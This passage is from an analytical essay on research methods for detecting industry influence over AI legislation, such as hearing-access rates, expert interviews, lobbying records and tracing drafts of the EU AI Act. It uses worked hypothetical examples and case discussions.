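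To find proposals missing from hearings, researchers can collect proposals from sources Congress doesn't control, such as dockets, state bills and news articles, and count how many reach a hearing and how many reach a vote. Suppose critics of the developers make 20 proposals for binding duties, of which five get a hearing and none gets a vote. Business groups also make 20 proposals, of which 12 get a hearing and four get a vote. The hearing rates would be 25 per cent for critics and 60 per cent for business groups, which shows unequal access to the agenda. Researchers can then compare this gap with the gap between the same groups on social media.

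A gap like this still has several possible causes. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate issues that somebody covertly kept off the agenda from issues that a more general bias kept off. The difference matters in practice because covert control should leave some trace, such as a chair's refusal, a withdrawn draft or a staff member's memory of a phone call, while a general bias may leave none.

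Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester, which Leach retells, shows how bias can arise without a conspiracy. University of California researchers developed the machine, which suited large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farmworkers sued over the use of tax money, many people dismissed the critics as opponents of technology or progress. A common belief about technology made the complaint seem unreasonable, so nobody had to suppress it.

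Leach sees a similar belief in Richard Blumenthal's remark that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen. She argues that it also makes legislators' work easier, since they can set aside problems that seem to come with an unstoppable technology. But Blumenthal could have reached the same view by counting votes. An interviewer could distinguish a shared belief from a realistic forecast by asking senators whether they would support a pause if they thought it could pass.

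### What interviews add

Private meetings rarely appear in public records, so Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most of the experts came from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, while two were congressional staff and four came from British or European organisations. They described private meetings, dinners and informational events. One said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would seem like a snub.

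Experts cited agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and industry's influence on academia in ten. They said companies steer officials towards competition with China, towards some uses of AI and away from others, or into technical detail. Researchers can't detect any of this from a witness list, but they might find some of it by reading testimony carefully.

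Flooding officials with more material than they can read came up only once. That fits a finding from a quite different source that businesses don't include unusually many citations in their docket comments.

An executive at an advocacy group compared the AI industry to nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible leaders on AI policy were independent of the industry and likely to remain so after working in government. This is a direct argument for the monopoly hypothesis, and researchers could test it by tracking the careers of congressional staff who draft AI bills. But most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

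The counts of 15 and 13 are limited evidence. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which probably prompted some answers. The researchers found interviewees partly through people they knew and didn't contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before almost all the federal disputes over state AI laws.

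Interviewees' memories also need checking against documents. One interviewee recalled that a senior aide to Schumer had joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum. But Google, Meta and others also had two people each on the official list. The aide's move may have helped Microsoft in other ways, but the number of its representatives isn't evidence that it did.

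A follow-up study should interview people who asked to testify but were not invited, since no public list includes them. It should also ask about specific dates, with questions such as "Who contacted you between the first and second drafts?" Interviewers can compare the answers with diaries and lobbying records, which they can't do with answers to a general question about influence.

Those records are partial but useful. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. One of their interviewees put industry's share of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year at 77 per cent. Business held only 42 per cent of the seats at the Senate forums, which suggests that guest lists understate its private access. But industry employs most lobbyists on many subjects, so its shares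 on AI should be compared with its shares on the same other issues used to compare the witness data.

Researchers could use the European register to estimate the size of the error by comparing industry's share of responses to the Commission's public consultations on AI with its share of registered meetings on the same subject. If its share of meetings is consistently about twice its share of responses, researchers studying an institution without a register would have a rough idea of how much they might be missing.

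### Power that comes from outside the subsystem

Some of the companies in the network may be powerful for reasons unrelated to AI policy. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) extend John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment come together. Kingdon called people who work to connect the three "policy entrepreneurs". Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh argue that large technology companies can act on all three at once, at every stage of policymaking and in many subsystems.

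If that is right, the same companies should dominate hearings on social media, cloud computing and defence procurement as well as AI. Researchers can test this by adding those subjects to the network as extra columns. High overlap across subjects would support the idea of very powerful firms and weaken the claim that frontier AI has its own monopoly. Taeihagh and his colleagues don't treat large technology companies as a single bloc, according to the National University of Singapore, where he works. They had also expected more clashes between these firms and governments than occurred.

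A company can gain leverage without lobbying if the government depends on it. *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes a loop in which the American government relies on technology firms for data storage, computing and increasingly analysis, and the firms use that reliance to shape the next round of policy and contracts. A dataset can record each developer's federal contracts, but a large contract alone is weak evidence of leverage, because the government is also a customer that can leave. An official citing the risk of losing a supplier as a reason for dropping a rule would be better evidence.

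### Following one rule from proposal to outcome

A researcher can connect the evidence that counts leave separate by tracing a single rule. The researcher collects every draft and lists each change that would help or hurt developers, then finds out who had asked for each change, when they asked, whom they met, and what officials had said before the meeting.

The European Union's AI Act is a promising case because its drafts are public and some of the requests are known. Wei and colleagues report that companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models. Companies also tried to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that the stricter rules would cover fewer models. Two of their interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded Mistral, a French AI company,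 and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

That looks like influence through personal connections, but France might have protected a national company without his help. The researcher would need to know whether the French government's position changed after he joined Mistral. The case also does not fit well with a monopoly of established developers, since Mistral was a start-up. It might instead show how quickly a newcomer with the right contacts could become an insider.

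The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large international AI events, and compares them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The patterns can serve as a checklist for searching drafts and emails. They can't show how often the methods work, because reporters at a summit see companies trying to influence governments long before anyone knows the result.

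The proposed American ban on enforcing state AI laws shows why a trace shouldn't stop at the first vote. The Senate's decision looked like a clear defeat for the companies that wanted to override state rules, but five months later the White House acted on part of their request without needing a vote in Congress.

Picking a famous bill would bias the result, since bills usually become famous through open conflict, which a monopoly tends to avoid. It would be fairer to trace a decision drawn at random from the list of contested decisions, plus one proposal that never received a hearing. The proposal will be harder to trace because there may be no drafts to compare. The researcher would have to start by asking the people who made it which offices they approached, then ask each office what happened to it.
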